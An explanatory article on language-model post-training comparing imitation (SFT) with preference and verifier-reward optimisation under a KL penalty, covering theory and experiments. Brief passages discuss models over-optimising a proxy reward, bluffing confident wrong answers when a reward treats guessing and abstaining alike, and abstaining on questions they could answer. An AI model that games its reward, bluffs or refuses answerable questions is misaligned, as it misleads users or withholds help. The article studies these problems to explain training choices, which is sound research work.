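# Why imitation is not enough: optimising preferences and verifier rewards under a KL penalty in RLHF, DPO and RLVR

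## What does a language model learn from demonstrations, comparisons and automatic checks?

A large language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to text. Developers first train it to predict the next piece of text across a very large collection of documents, a stage called pretraining. In post-training, they adapt it to answer questions and carry out tasks. Post-training usually starts with more imitation, this time of good responses that people or other models have written. Most developers then train the model further on a score that comes from human preferences or from a program that checks answers.

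A score only approximates what developers want, and training on it can make a model's outputs very different from those it produced before. Many methods therefore subtract a penalty for diverging from a frozen earlier copy of the model. Researchers want to know what training on the score adds to imitation, and what the penalty does.

### A model as a policy

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given a prompt and the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. A program draws one token from these probabilities, appends it and repeats until the response is complete.

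Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that trains a system by rewarding its actions, has a word for this kind of object. A policy is a rule that assigns probabilities to actions in a given situation. Here the situation is the prompt x and the action is the whole response y. The policy, written π, gives a response the product of its token probabilities:

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_t \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

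where $y_t$ is the token at position t and $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before it. If three tokens have probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, the response they form has probability 0.36. Training changes the network's parameters, and with them these probabilities.

Pretraining alone produces a policy that continues documents. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on post-training, compares how two models continue the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base, which had only been pretrained, named George W. Bush and then continued with the governor of Florida, executive orders and calendar trivia. Tülu 3 405B, a post-trained model, named Bush, gave his dates in office and stopped. Both outputs contain the right name, so the example mostly shows a difference in form.

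### Three signals for one prompt

One prompt that allows all three kinds of training signal is "A train leaves at 14:35 and the journey takes 2 hours 50 minutes. When does it arrive?"

A demonstration is a response for the model to copy. For example, given a prompt asking when a train arrives, someone writes that two hours after 14:35 is 16:35 and another 50 minutes makes 17:25, so the train arrives at 17:25. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) raises the probability of exactly those tokens after that prompt.

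A comparison consists of two responses and a judgement of which is better. For example, an annotator who likes to see the working would prefer a response that shows it to one that gives only "17:25". The annotator writes no text, and the comparison doesn't show why they preferred that response or how strongly. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (2026) briefly describes the two main ways developers use such pairs. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they fit a reward model, a network that scores any response, and then optimise the policy against it. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), they train the policy on the pairs without a separate reward model.

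An automatic check needs a verifier, a program or rule that accepts or rejects a response. For the train problem, the verifier extracts the final time and compares it with 17:25. Both responses above earn a 1, and a response that ends in 17:15 earns a 0. A verifier can also run a test suite on code or confirm that a model called the right tool with the right arguments, according to Calvin University's teaching slides on the training pipeline. Training on such verdicts is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). According to the same slides, a pass-or-fail reward is the same for a 5-line solution and a 500-line one.

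So the comparison can distinguish between two correct answers, which this verifier cannot do, but the verifier needs no annotator for each new response. Both give feedback on the whole response and can mark it as something to avoid, whereas a demonstration only supplies text to imitate. Lambert stresses this difference for preferences.

### From signals to objectives

SFT turns the demonstration into a loss, a number that training tries to make small. The loss is the negative log-probability of the demonstrated tokens:

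$$L_{\text{SFT}} = -\sum_t \log \pi(y^*_t \mid x, y^*_{<t})$$

where y\* is the demonstration, and training averages the loss over the dataset. For the three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, the contributions are 0.11, 0.22 and 0.69, using natural logarithms. The least expected token accounts for most of the total. A correct answer in other words does not appear in the formula at all, unless someone has also put it in the dataset.

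With a reward, the quantity to maximise is the average score of the responses that the policy itself produces:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\,[\,r(x,y)\,]$$

Here D is a collection of prompts, r is the reward, and E means an average over the draws written beneath it. *Select and Improve* (2026), a paper on post-training for reasoning, puts the two objectives side by side. The main difference in notation is that the response y is drawn from a dataset in SFT but from the policy π in the reward objective. With a verifier that returns 1 or 0, J is the policy's accuracy when it samples its answers, so a policy that gets the train question right in 30 of 100 attempts scores 0.3 on that prompt.

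The basic way to increase J is the policy gradient. The training program samples a response, scores it, and compares the score with a baseline, the score it would expect for that prompt. It then nudges the parameters so that a better-than-expected response becomes more probable and a worse-than-expected one less probable. In a formula:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\,[\,A(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,]$$

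The symbol θ stands for the parameters, and $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the direction in which to move them to make y more likely. A is the advantage, the reward minus the baseline. If the policy gets the train question right half the time, a correct response has an advantage of +0.5 and a wrong one −0.5. As Lambert explains, a baseline that depends only on the prompt leaves the average update unchanged and makes individual updates less noisy. The reward enters as a plain number, so training doesn't require differentiating through the verifier, and a test suite can serve as one.

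The SFT update has nearly the same form. It follows $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y^* \mid x)$ with a fixed weight of 1 on every demonstration, so *Distill Where You Fail* (2026) treats SFT as a reinforcement learning algorithm that runs on someone else's data. That is a fair reading of the formula, but two differences remain. SFT never gives a demonstration a negative weight, and the policy does not generate the text it is trained on.

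That second difference is between on-policy and off-policy learning. Learning is on-policy when the current policy produced the responses, and off-policy when they came from anything else, such as a person, a stronger model or an old version of the same model. In practice, the distinction is a matter of degree. Lambert notes that engineers often take one to four gradient steps on a batch before they sample again, so any step after the first uses responses from a slightly older policy. He also notes that in large systems, the machines that generate text may run slightly older parameters than the machines that train.

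### KL divergence in both directions

To penalise drift, a developer has to measure it. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average log-ratio of two distributions' probabilities over samples from the first:

$$\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_y P(y)\,\log\frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}$$

The KL divergence between two probability distributions P and Q is zero when they are identical and positive otherwise. Swapping P and Q can change its value, so it is not a distance in the ordinary sense.

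Suppose that responses to the train question come in just two sorts, those that show the working and those that give the bare time. A fixed distribution F splits evenly between them. A policy shows the working 90% of the time. Starting from F, the divergence is 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.1), which is −0.29 + 0.80 = 0.51. Starting from the policy, it is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5), or 0.53 − 0.16 = 0.37. The gap widens as the policy abandons the bare answer:

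| Policy's split (working / bare) | KL(F, policy) | KL(policy, F) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% / 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 90% / 10% | 0.51 | 0.37 |
| 99% / 1% | 1.61 | 0.64 |
| 100% / 0% | infinite | 0.69 |

Now let F be the demonstrations. The middle column is then the forward KL, from data to policy, and SFT minimises it. The proof takes one line. Splitting the logarithm gives

$$\mathrm{KL}(\text{data} \,\|\, \pi) = -H(\text{data}) + L_{\text{SFT}}$$

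where H is the entropy of the data, a measure of how varied the demonstrations are, and $L_{\text{SFT}}$ is the average loss. Nothing in H depends on the policy, so lowering the loss and lowering the forward KL are the same operation. Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, give this identity, and it is standard.

*Understanding and Exploiting Anisotropy in Post-Training* (2026) proves that if all possible responses are split into any two groups, the two-outcome sum for those groups is a lower bound on the full forward KL. So if the demonstrations put some weight on a group and the policy's weight on it falls toward zero, the forward KL grows without limit, as in the last row of the table.

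The KL penalty uses the reverse direction, from policy to reference. Let F be the reference policy, the frozen model from which developers measure drift. The right-hand column is then the reverse KL, which never exceeds 0.69 in this example, so the penalty is modest even if the policy stops giving bare answers altogether. The penalty rises steeply when the policy often produces something that the reference almost never would. If the reference gave the bare time in only 1% of responses and the policy did so in half, the penalty would be 1.61, and it would be infinite if the reference gave the bare time zero probability. Textbooks call the forward direction mass-covering and the reverse direction mode-seeking for these reasons. These labels describe the formulas, and it takes experiments to find out how a trained network behaves.

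The reverse direction is also convenient to estimate, because it averages over the policy's own samples, which the training program has already generated for scoring. In *Lecture 10* of his post-training course, Lambert shows how to calculate it by running the sampled tokens through both models, adding up the log-probabilities each model assigns, and subtracting the reference's total from the policy's. A response with log-probability −20 under the policy and −26 under the reference contributes 6. A single sample can give a negative value, although the true divergence is never negative. Practitioners watch the estimate during a run, and according to Lambert a very large value usually means a bug or a broken model.

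### The penalised objective and the training pipeline

Putting the reward and the penalty together gives the objective that most of these methods share, at least as a starting point:

$$\max_\pi \;\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The second term also averages over prompts. The number β sets the exchange rate between reward and drift. Return to the train question, with an evenly split reference, and suppose that a reward model gives 1 to a response with working and 0 to a bare time. At β = 1, a policy that shows its working 90% of the time has an objective of 0.90 − 0.37 = 0.53, and moving to 99% lowers this to 0.35. At β = 0.1 the same move raises the objective from 0.86 to 0.93. The reward is identical in both cases, and only the price of drift has changed. (The objective also has an exact maximiser,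 which reweights the reference policy according to reward.)

Papers use different notation for the weight on the KL penalty, which can cause mistakes. *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (2026) uses λ for the weight. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* uses β for an inverse quantity, so a larger β there means a weaker penalty. Below, a larger β always keeps the policy closer to the reference.

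The reference policy is usually the model produced by SFT. Reward optimisation starts from the same model, so the KL penalty is initially zero. Lambert traces KL control to work by Jaques and colleagues in 2017. Ziegler and colleagues, who first applied RLHF to language models in 2019, adjusted β during training. They set a target for the divergence and used a controller that raised β when the divergence was above the target and lowered β when it was below, by at most 2% per adjustment. Developers later moved to small constant values of β, and many who train against verifiers now omit the penalty.

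The usual pipeline is pretraining, then SFT, then reward optimisation. Lambert argues that effective RLHF needs a strong starting point, because developers have no settled best practice for training reward models and the reward is at best a proxy, which the policy can over-optimise. His accounts of three well-documented recipes show how the mix of signals has shifted. InstructGPT (2022) is OpenAI's instruction-following model, trained with PPO (proximal policy optimisation, an algorithm that limits the size of each update). Tülu 3 (2024) is a fully open recipe, and DeepSeek-R1 (2025) is a model trained to reason at length before answering.

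| Recipe | Demonstrations | Comparisons | Automatic checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | about 10,000 examples | 33,000 prompts for the reward model, 31,000 for RLHF | none |
| Tülu 3 | about 1 million examples | about 1 million pairs | about 10,000 prompts |
| DeepSeek-R1 | over 100,000 at the start, about 800,000 later | reward models in the final stage | large-scale training on reasoning problems, and more in the final stage |

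DeepSeek-R1's training also departs from this order. Its developers sampled responses from a model partway through reward optimisation, kept the good ones, and used them as demonstrations for another round of SFT before a last round of reinforcement learning. Several recipes from 2026 depart further. Developers first train separate specialists with SFT and reinforcement learning. By Lambert's count, Kimi K3 used nine specialists and Nemotron 3 Ultra more than ten. They then train one final model to imitate the specialists on text that the final model itself generates, which makes this last stage on-policy imitation.

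## Why might copying good examples not be enough?

A developer with enough excellent demonstrations may not need a reward. Researchers have given five main arguments for using one. Several come from the theory of imitation learning, which developed around robots and game-playing programs, and where SFT is called behaviour cloning. Each argument has a serious reply, and some of the replies change what the argument supports.

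### The demonstrators' mistakes

A policy that copies its demonstrators perfectly also copies their errors. If 30% of the people who answer the train question write 17:15, the SFT loss is lowest when the policy writes 17:15 in 30% of its responses. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu et al., 2024) proves a general version. If several experts answer the same prompts equally often, and the learner has unlimited data and can represent any policy, the policy with the lowest loss is the average of the experts' distributions. Its expected reward is the average of the experts' expected rewards, so it cannot exceed the best expert's.

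The proof covers only sampling from the unadjusted learned probabilities. In practice, developers often lower the temperature τ. This setting raises each probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results to sum to one. Suppose 60% of demonstrators answer 17:25 and the rest split evenly among four wrong times. At τ = 1 the imitator is right 60% of the time. At τ = 0.5 it is right 90% of the time, and near zero it is almost always right. Zhang and colleagues treat low-temperature sampling as a majority vote among the experts. They prove that an imitator beats its best expert at low enough temperatures if and only if its most probable answers do.

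Zhang and colleagues tested this on chess by training transformers with 50 million parameters to predict the text of human games from the website Lichess, using only players below a chosen rating. At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both played at roughly 1500. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not play above 1500. They think this is because moves in common positions varied less in that dataset, which leaves fewer individual blunders for a vote to cancel.

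So imitation is limited by the demonstrators' consensus rather than by the best individual demonstrator. But voting makes a shared mistake more frequent. If 60% of demonstrators wrongly answer 17:15, the low-temperature policy gives that answer nearly every time, whereas a verifier would still reward the minority's correct answer of 17:25. Zhang and colleagues claim only that low temperature removes noise, and say they have no evidence that it produces new abstract reasoning.

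This denoising may not be the only way a model can outperform its sources. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) distinguish it from skill selection and skill generalisation. They generated training data from simulated experts with different areas of knowledge, and found that several kinds of diversity in the data help a model outperform those experts.

### Errors that accumulate over a long response

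During SFT, a model predicts each token from the demonstrator's earlier tokens, but in use it has to continue from its own. Suppose it makes a fatal mistake at each token with probability 0.1%, independently of the other tokens. The probability that a 1,000-token response contains no fatal mistake is then 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. For 5,000 tokens, it is about 0.7%.

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, gave the classic bound for this problem. Let ε be the probability that the imitator departs from the expert's action, averaged over the situations that the expert gets into. Let T be the number of steps, each with a cost between 0 and 1, and let C be the expected total cost. Then

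$$C(\hat\pi) \le C(\pi^*) + T^2\varepsilon$$

where $\pi^*$ is the expert and $\hat\pi$ the imitator. The length enters twice because a longer task has more chances for a first mistake and more steps left to spoil after it. At ε = 0.001, a policy that never recovers from a mistake spends on average about 5 steps out of 100 astray, but 368 out of 1,000. A policy that recovers at once makes an average of 0.1 mistakes in 100 steps and 1 in 1,000.

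Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, proposed DAgger as a remedy. The imitator acts, the expert labels each situation it reached with the action the expert would have taken, and the imitator trains on the enlarged dataset. The extra loss then grows roughly as uTε, where u is the most loss that one wrong action can add if the expert takes over afterwards. This growth is linear in T if the expert can recover within a few steps, because u stays small, but u can grow with T if a mistake can't be undone. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) proves that without additional assumptions no algorithm can beat quadratic growth in T, even if it can query the expert as it goes.

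Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, argue that this picture is too pessimistic about the loss that language models actually use. For an expert who always acts the same way in the same situation, they prove that with probability at least 1 − δ,

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \le 8R\,\frac{\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

Here J is expected total reward, R is the largest total reward a response can earn, n is the number of demonstrations and |Π| is the number of policies the learner can choose from. The formula does not include the length of the response.

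The error bound does not depend on response length because the SFT loss adds up log-probabilities over the whole demonstration, so minimising it fits the distribution of whole responses. Foster and colleagues show that the probability of departing from the expert anywhere in a response is at most a constant divided by n, the number of demonstrations. The 37% calculation holds the error per token at 0.1% however long the response gets. Under the theorem's conditions, longer demonstrations also supply more tokens to learn from, and the error per token falls enough to offset the extra length.

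Those conditions are demanding:

- One of the available policies must match the expert exactly.
- The policy must share parameters across steps, as a transformer does. Otherwise log |Π| itself grows with length.
- The total reward must stay bounded as responses get longer. A verifier that returns 1 or 0 satisfies this, but if every step earns its own reward, R and the bound grow linearly with length.

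Human writers also vary their wording. When an expert's choices are random in this way, the leading term of the gap shrinks as 1/√n instead of 1/n, where n is the number of demonstrations. Halving the gap then takes about four times as many demonstrations instead of twice as many.

An exact match seems the least plausible of these conditions for a real language model. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025) shows that when no available policy matches the expert, the multiplier on the unavoidable mismatch can grow in proportion to length in the worst case, and suggests that an efficient algorithm is unlikely to do much better. Foster and colleagues' experiments fit this reading. The gap between imitator and expert did not grow with length on a simulated walking task or an Atari game, but it did when they trained transformers to close sequences of brackets,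 a task where longer sequences require a more complex network to represent the expert.

Length alone therefore doesn't make imitation fail, but an imperfect imitator is still at risk where mistakes are hard to correct. A language model cannot delete a token, but it can write a correction, and training on its own responses gives it practice at continuing after its own mistakes. DAgger provides the same practice without any reward. Compounding errors are therefore mainly a reason to use on-policy data. They are a reason to use a reward only because scoring a model's own responses usually takes less work than having an expert rewrite them.

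### A loss without negative examples

Probabilities sum to one, so making a demonstration more likely must make other responses less likely, but the SFT loss doesn't distinguish correct alternatives from incorrect ones. Suppose a policy answers the train question with "17:25" half the time, "17:15" 40% of the time and "5:25 pm" 10% of the time. A demonstration of "17:25" counts equally against the other two answers, although "5:25 pm" is also correct. A verifier that recognises both time formats scores correct answers 1 and incorrect answers 0, for an average of 0.6. Subtracting this average gives both correct answers an advantage of +0.4 and "17:15" an advantage of −0.6.

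Yoav Goldberg (2023) gives an argument from learning theory for why language models might need reinforcement learning. A careless or hostile teacher who chooses all the examples can leave out the ones that would expose a wrong hypothesis. If the learner can propose its own answers, the teacher can no longer hide the error, provided the teacher marks them truthfully. Goldberg is less convinced by the related argument that SFT penalises harmless rewording, because supervised training works well in practice.

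The natural reply is that good demonstrations carry the negative signal implicitly. Demonstrators who never write 17:15 provide evidence against it, and with unlimited data an unrestricted policy would learn to stop writing it. One might try to speed this up by treating the policy's own samples as bad examples and the demonstrations as good ones. A method called SPIN (self-play fine-tuning) does this. But Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, prove that for a linear version of SPIN the expected update is identical to that of SFT. The extra term lowers the probability of every sampled response with the same weight, and its average is zero:

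$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\,[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)] = 0$$

Pushing down every response the policy writes, in proportion to how often it writes it, has no effect on average. Negative feedback can therefore add something only if it distinguishes between the policy's own responses.

Foster and colleagues construct a two-step problem in which a learner benefits greatly from acting for itself and getting feedback. The expert's behaviour is complicated, but the value of each action is easy to learn. A learner that acts for itself and observes the values of the available actions soon matches the expert's performance. The problem can be set up so that a learner restricted to the expert's recorded demonstrations needs arbitrarily many of them, even if the recordings include those values for every situation. Foster and colleagues call a closely related construction somewhat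 contrived, so the result proves that such a benefit can exist but doesn't show how large it is for language.

### Facts the model does not know

Goldberg considers another argument more important for chatbots. It applies to questions that a model must answer from what it learned in pretraining, such as the common causes of flu, but not to summarising a supplied document or writing a story.

Suppose an annotator writes a correct answer to such a question. If the model already associates the fact with the question, SFT usefully reinforces drawing on stored knowledge. If it doesn't, SFT still raises the probability of a confident, specific answer. The model may just memorise this one fact, which does little harm, but if it generalises, it learns to produce confident answers that its stored knowledge doesn't support. The annotator can't tell whether the model already has the fact, because nobody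 has a list of what it has stored.

Goldberg credits the core of this argument to John Schulman's lecture *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: Progress and Challenges* (2023). Schulman, then at OpenAI, argued that behaviour cloning is not enough to prevent hallucination, in which a model states falsehoods as facts. Goldberg adds that when developers train one model on another's answers, the student model learns to assert facts that only the teacher had, and may also learn to decline questions it could have answered.

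A reward can account for the difference because it applies to what the model actually produces. Made-up answers are usually wrong and score badly. Goldberg suggests a high score for a correct answer, a medium-low one for "I don't know" and a strongly negative one for a wrong answer. For example, let these be 1, 0 and −k. A policy that is right with probability p expects p − k(1 − p) from answering, so answering beats abstaining only when

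$$p > \frac{k}{1+k}$$

At k = 3, answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining only when the model is more than 75% confident. But the simple verifier for the train question gives 0 to both a wrong answer and "I don't know". This is equivalent to k = 0, so guessing is worthwhile whenever the model has any chance of being right. A reward therefore discourages bluffing only if the developer scores a wrong answer lower than an abstention.

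Supervised training can partly teach a model when to say "I don't know". A developer could sample the model's responses to questions with known answers, find the questions it usually gets wrong, and write demonstrations of "I don't know" for those. This fits the demonstrations to the model, but it requires checking the model's own responses, which is most of what a verifier does. Reinforcement learning can't reward a policy for saying "I don't know" if it never does, so Goldberg proposes training on some supervised examples first. He also worries that either method could teach a model to abstain too often.

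Goldberg's claim that this argument "provably holds" is too strong. The argument does show that demonstrations can reward a model for making unsupported claims. But whether training on a few thousand unfamiliar facts teaches a model to invent others is an empirical question, and Goldberg reports no experiment.

### Judging is often easier than producing

Some problems have solutions that are hard to find but easy to check. Swamy and colleagues give the example of a maze. Checking a route only requires seeing whether it reaches the goal without passing through a wall, while producing one requires knowing which way to go at every point. If a judge is simpler than a producer, it should take less data to learn, and a developer could then use the judge to train the producer.

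A strong objection to using a reward model as the judge is that we could train the policy directly on the human comparisons instead. Everything the reward model has learned about human preferences came from that fixed set of comparisons. By the data processing inequality, a basic result in information theory, processing data cannot add information about its source, so the reward model can at best preserve what was in the comparisons. Sampling new responses and scoring them with the reward model doesn't add information about human preferences either, since no human looks at them.

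Swamy and colleagues make the objection precise before they answer it. They prove that if the policies and the reward models can represent the same set of reward functions, and if optimisation is exact, then both routes end at the same policy. (A verifier is less exposed to this objection. When a test suite passes or fails a new program, the verdict can be information that the demonstrations never contained.)

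Their experiments contradict the equivalence. They trained models from the Pythia family to summarise posts, using human comparisons between summaries. The offline method was DPO on those comparisons. For the online method, they trained a reward model on the same comparisons, sampled 25 summaries per prompt from the policy, and ran DPO on the summaries with the highest and lowest rewards. Both methods used the same starting model and hyperparameters. With GPT-4o as the judge, the online method won clearly. It also improved a policy already trained with offline DPO, without any new human data.

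Swamy and colleagues then checked several explanations for the gap:

| Possible explanation | Evidence against it as the whole story |
|---|---|
| On-policy samples are valuable in themselves | The reward model that labels them learned from the same comparisons |
| Online training keeps the policy closer to the reference policy | Both methods used the same regulariser, and the gap remained |
| Extra samples make the optimisation easier | Nearly tripling the training set with new prompts barely helped |
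| Reward models make better use of varied data | Online training still helped when all the comparisons came from one policy |

They also found that ordinary reward models, which score a whole response at once, were better than reward models built from a policy's token probabilities at classifying held-out comparisons and at picking the best of many sampled summaries. This fits the idea that reward models generalise better, but it does not explain why they would when the training data and starting model are the same.

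Swamy and colleagues favour an explanation based on the gap between generating and verifying. On this account, the two-stage method first learns a relatively simple reward function, then uses reinforcement learning to search only among policies that are optimal for simple reward functions, whereas direct training has to search among all policies. The data holds the same information in both cases, but the two-stage method needs less data to find a good policy. This advantage should disappear with unlimited comparisons.

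This explanation can be tested. If summaries are easier to judge than to write, a small reward model should do about as well as a large one, and it did. If there is no gap between generating and verifying, online training should stop helping. Swamy and colleagues removed the gap in two ways. First, they cut the summaries to two words, which makes writing one about as simple as judging one, and the online advantage shrank to about one percentage point at most. Second, they replaced human preferences with ROUGE-L, a metric that counts how many of a summary's words appear in the same order in a human-written reference. A judge for ROUGE-L has to contain the reference summary, so it can also output that summary. With this metric, the online method gave no improvement, even though there was still room for some, since a further round of offline training raised the score slightly.

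This is the best available answer to the objection, but it rests on one task and one family of fairly small models. Two-word summaries also differ from full ones in more than how hard they are to write, and may leave less room for any method to improve. Swamy and colleagues describe their result only as a failure to falsify the hypothesis. They also trained models with both methods on smaller and smaller fractions of the comparisons and found a steady gap of 10 to 12 points in win rate. This fits their account, but it doesn't test the prediction that the gap would close with enough data.

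### Inferring a reward from demonstrations

The same reasoning applies when the data is demonstrations instead of comparisons. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function that would make the demonstrated behaviour optimal or nearly so, then trains a policy to maximise it. Ng and Russell argued for this in 2000 on the grounds that a reward function is often simpler than the behaviour it produces. For example, a driver's thousands of steering movements might follow from a wish to arrive quickly without hitting anything.

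SFT imitates without a reward, but inverse reinforcement learning is also a form of imitation, and it infers a reward from the demonstrations. A developer who has only demonstrations can therefore still train on the policy's own responses. The method typically compares those responses with the demonstrations and lowers the reward for behaviour that the demonstrators don't show. It also suits text because each action just adds one token to the existing text, whereas in robotics the effect of an action is often unknown. Foster and colleagues note that earlier work obtained better dependence on length when the learner knows how actions change the situation.

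Learning a reward from demonstrations does not always improve on imitating them. The equivalence between SPIN and SFT shows that comparing samples with demonstrations can reduce to ordinary imitation, and Swamy and colleagues argue that learning a reward first helps only if the reward is simpler than the policy. Demonstrations are also consistent with many different rewards. A reward that gives every response the same score makes any behaviour optimal, including the demonstrated behaviour, so the method needs some further principle to choose among the candidates. Finally, an algorithm that assumes the demonstrators acted well will treat a mistake they all share as something they were trying to achieve.

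## What do experiments show when imitation and reward optimisation are compared?

Theory does not settle how much a reward adds to imitation in practice. Experiments have produced conflicting results, largely because their imitating models copied different data. If one model copies mediocre answers while another learns from a strong judge, the gap in their performance reflects the quality of the data as well as the training method.

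### Human feedback and AI feedback

The first large comparisons favoured optimising a reward over imitation. In *Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback*, Stiennon and colleagues (2020) asked people to choose between a model's summary of a Reddit post and the one written by the post's author. People preferred the summaries of an RLHF model with 1.3 billion parameters 61% of the time, and those of a supervised model about ten times as large 43% of the time. But the supervised model learned from summaries written by Reddit users, while the RLHF model's reward came from comparisons made by paid annotators, so the two training signals differed in quality as well as in kind. OpenAI's InstructGPT work (2022) extended the method to general instructions, and annotators again preferred RLHF models to models of the same size trained only with SFT.

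Many developers have since replaced human annotators with strong language models. In a common recipe for open models, GPT-3.5 wrote the demonstrations and the stronger GPT-4 made the comparisons. Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, asked whether the second stage was mostly making up for a weak teacher in the first. They took instructions from ShareGPT, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and trained several base models in three ways:

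- SFT on GPT-3.5's answers.
- SFT on GPT-3.5's answers to 10% of the instructions, then DPO on GPT-4's comparisons for the other 90%.
- SFT on GPT-4's answers.

They scored the results with AlpacaEval, in which a judge model compares each response with one from an older OpenAI model on 805 instructions. Training on GPT-4's comparisons after SFT on GPT-3.5's answers raised the win rate, in some cases by more than 10 percentage points. But SFT on GPT-4's answers matched or beat this two-stage recipe for every base model, even though the test favoured the comparisons, since GPT-4 both made them and judged the results. The pattern was the same when Claude made the comparisons and judged the results. When the first stage already used GPT-4's answers, GPT-4's comparisons added very little.

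This fits Swamy and colleagues' view that a reward model helps when judging an answer is easier than producing one. GPT-4 can write a good answer about as well as it can recognise one, so its comparisons add little information beyond its answers. People often find comparing two answers much easier than writing one, so Sharma and colleagues warn against extending their result to human feedback. Their main experiments also used DPO on a fixed set of preference pairs, which makes them weaker evidence about methods that keep scoring new responses.

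### What happens when the rules change

A model can do well on its training task without learning anything that transfers. Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, tested for this by changing the rules of two tasks after training. In a card game, the model had to combine four cards into an expression equal to 24. The jack, queen and king each counted as 10 during training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In a street navigation task, the model learned to answer with compass directions and then had to answer with "left" and "right". The prompt always stated the current rule.

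Both methods started from the same Llama-3.2-Vision-11B checkpoint, which had already received some SFT. One copy then received more SFT and the other received PPO with a verifier, with equal computation for each. The table gives percentages under the changed rule.

| Task | Shared start | After RL | After more SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card game, text | 11.5 | 15.0 | 3.4 |
| Card game, images | 11.2 | 14.2 | 5.6 |
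| Navigation, text | 80.8 | 91.8 | 1.3 |
| Navigation, images | 35.7 | 45.0 | 2.5 |

The navigation figures are accuracy per step, so 91.8% is the share of individual moves that were correct, not the share of routes completed. RL's gain in the card game also depended on letting the model revise its answer after feedback from the verifier. On the text version with the changed rule, RL gained 5.99 points with ten rounds of verification but only 0.48 with one.

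The fall from 80.8% to 1.3% is so steep that the model seems unlikely to have simply forgotten how to navigate. Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, investigated a similar collapse with the card game and Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. They trained models on the moves "up", "down", "left" and "right", then gave the moves new names in the prompt. Qwen2.5-7B's success rate fell from 98% to zero. They then built a test in which the prompt specified the new names but the grader accepted only the old ones, and the same model scored 93%. So it could still solve the puzzles, but it ignored the instructions about move names, which had never varied during training.

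The remedy was to vary them. For each training example, Lin and colleagues replaced the four moves with random words and explained the mapping in the prompt. This fixed the renamed puzzles but not harder ones, for which they added demonstrations that showed the reasoning. These are the success rates for Qwen2.5-7B on Sokoban:

| Training | Original rules | Moves renamed with random symbols | Larger grid, two boxes |
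|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on answers | 98% | 0% | 19% |
| SFT on answers, varied prompts | 91% | 84% | 9% |
| SFT on reasoning | 100% | 22% | 28% |
| SFT on reasoning, varied prompts | 100% | 100% | 40% |
| RL after brief SFT | 90% | 55% | 10% |

On nearly every test in both tasks, SFT with varied prompts and reasoning beat RL. The exception was a five-card version of the card game, where Llama-3.1-8B reached 37% with RL and 23% with the best SFT. The RL baseline may have been weak, since the RL-trained Llama solved only 43% of Sokoban puzzles under the original rules. Lin and colleagues also chose each method's best checkpoint by its average score on these same tests, which inflates the reported scores for all methods.

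More importantly, Lin and colleagues generated the reasoning demonstrations with a Qwen3-8B model that they had first trained with RL on each task, and they threw out its incorrect responses. The experiment therefore shows that a second model can learn by imitation what RL taught the first one, but not that the developer could have skipped RL.

Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) raise another concern in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, that RL usually sees far more data than SFT. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics problems and tested it on mathematics and twelve other reasoning tasks. RL with GRPO, which scores each response against others for the same prompt, raised the average score on the other tasks from 33.8 to 43.8. SFT on one correct response per problem did about as well as RL on mathematics but worse on the other tasks.

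However, RL had generated eight responses per problem. When Hou and colleagues ran SFT on as many correct responses as were used in RL, about 39,000, it came close to RL on the other tasks. They then added about 98,000 responses with wrong final answers to match RL's total, and SFT caught up with RL. They suggest that these responses helped because many still contain correct intermediate steps. SFT on the best mixture, with 90% of responses from the RL-trained model and 10% from the larger Qwen3-14B, beat RL.

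Some of the original gap also seems to come from answer format. On MMLU-Pro, one of the twelve tasks and a multiple-choice test with up to ten options per question, the RL-trained model scored 45.7. The model trained on Qwen3-14B's answers scored 1.1, far below what guessing would score, probably because the grader couldn't find a usable answer in most of that model's responses.

Hou and colleagues also offer a theoretical explanation. They had another model label the solution methods in the training data, and found a few common methods and many rare ones. A larger dataset includes more of the rare methods, which were useful on other tasks. They prove that, in a simplified one-layer transformer, SFT transfers well for methods that are common enough in its data and fails at least half the time for very rare ones, while RL learns all the correct methods equally. But the proof assumes RL has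 the exact expected reward, so RL never has to discover a rare method by sampling, which is a large part of the difficulty in practice.

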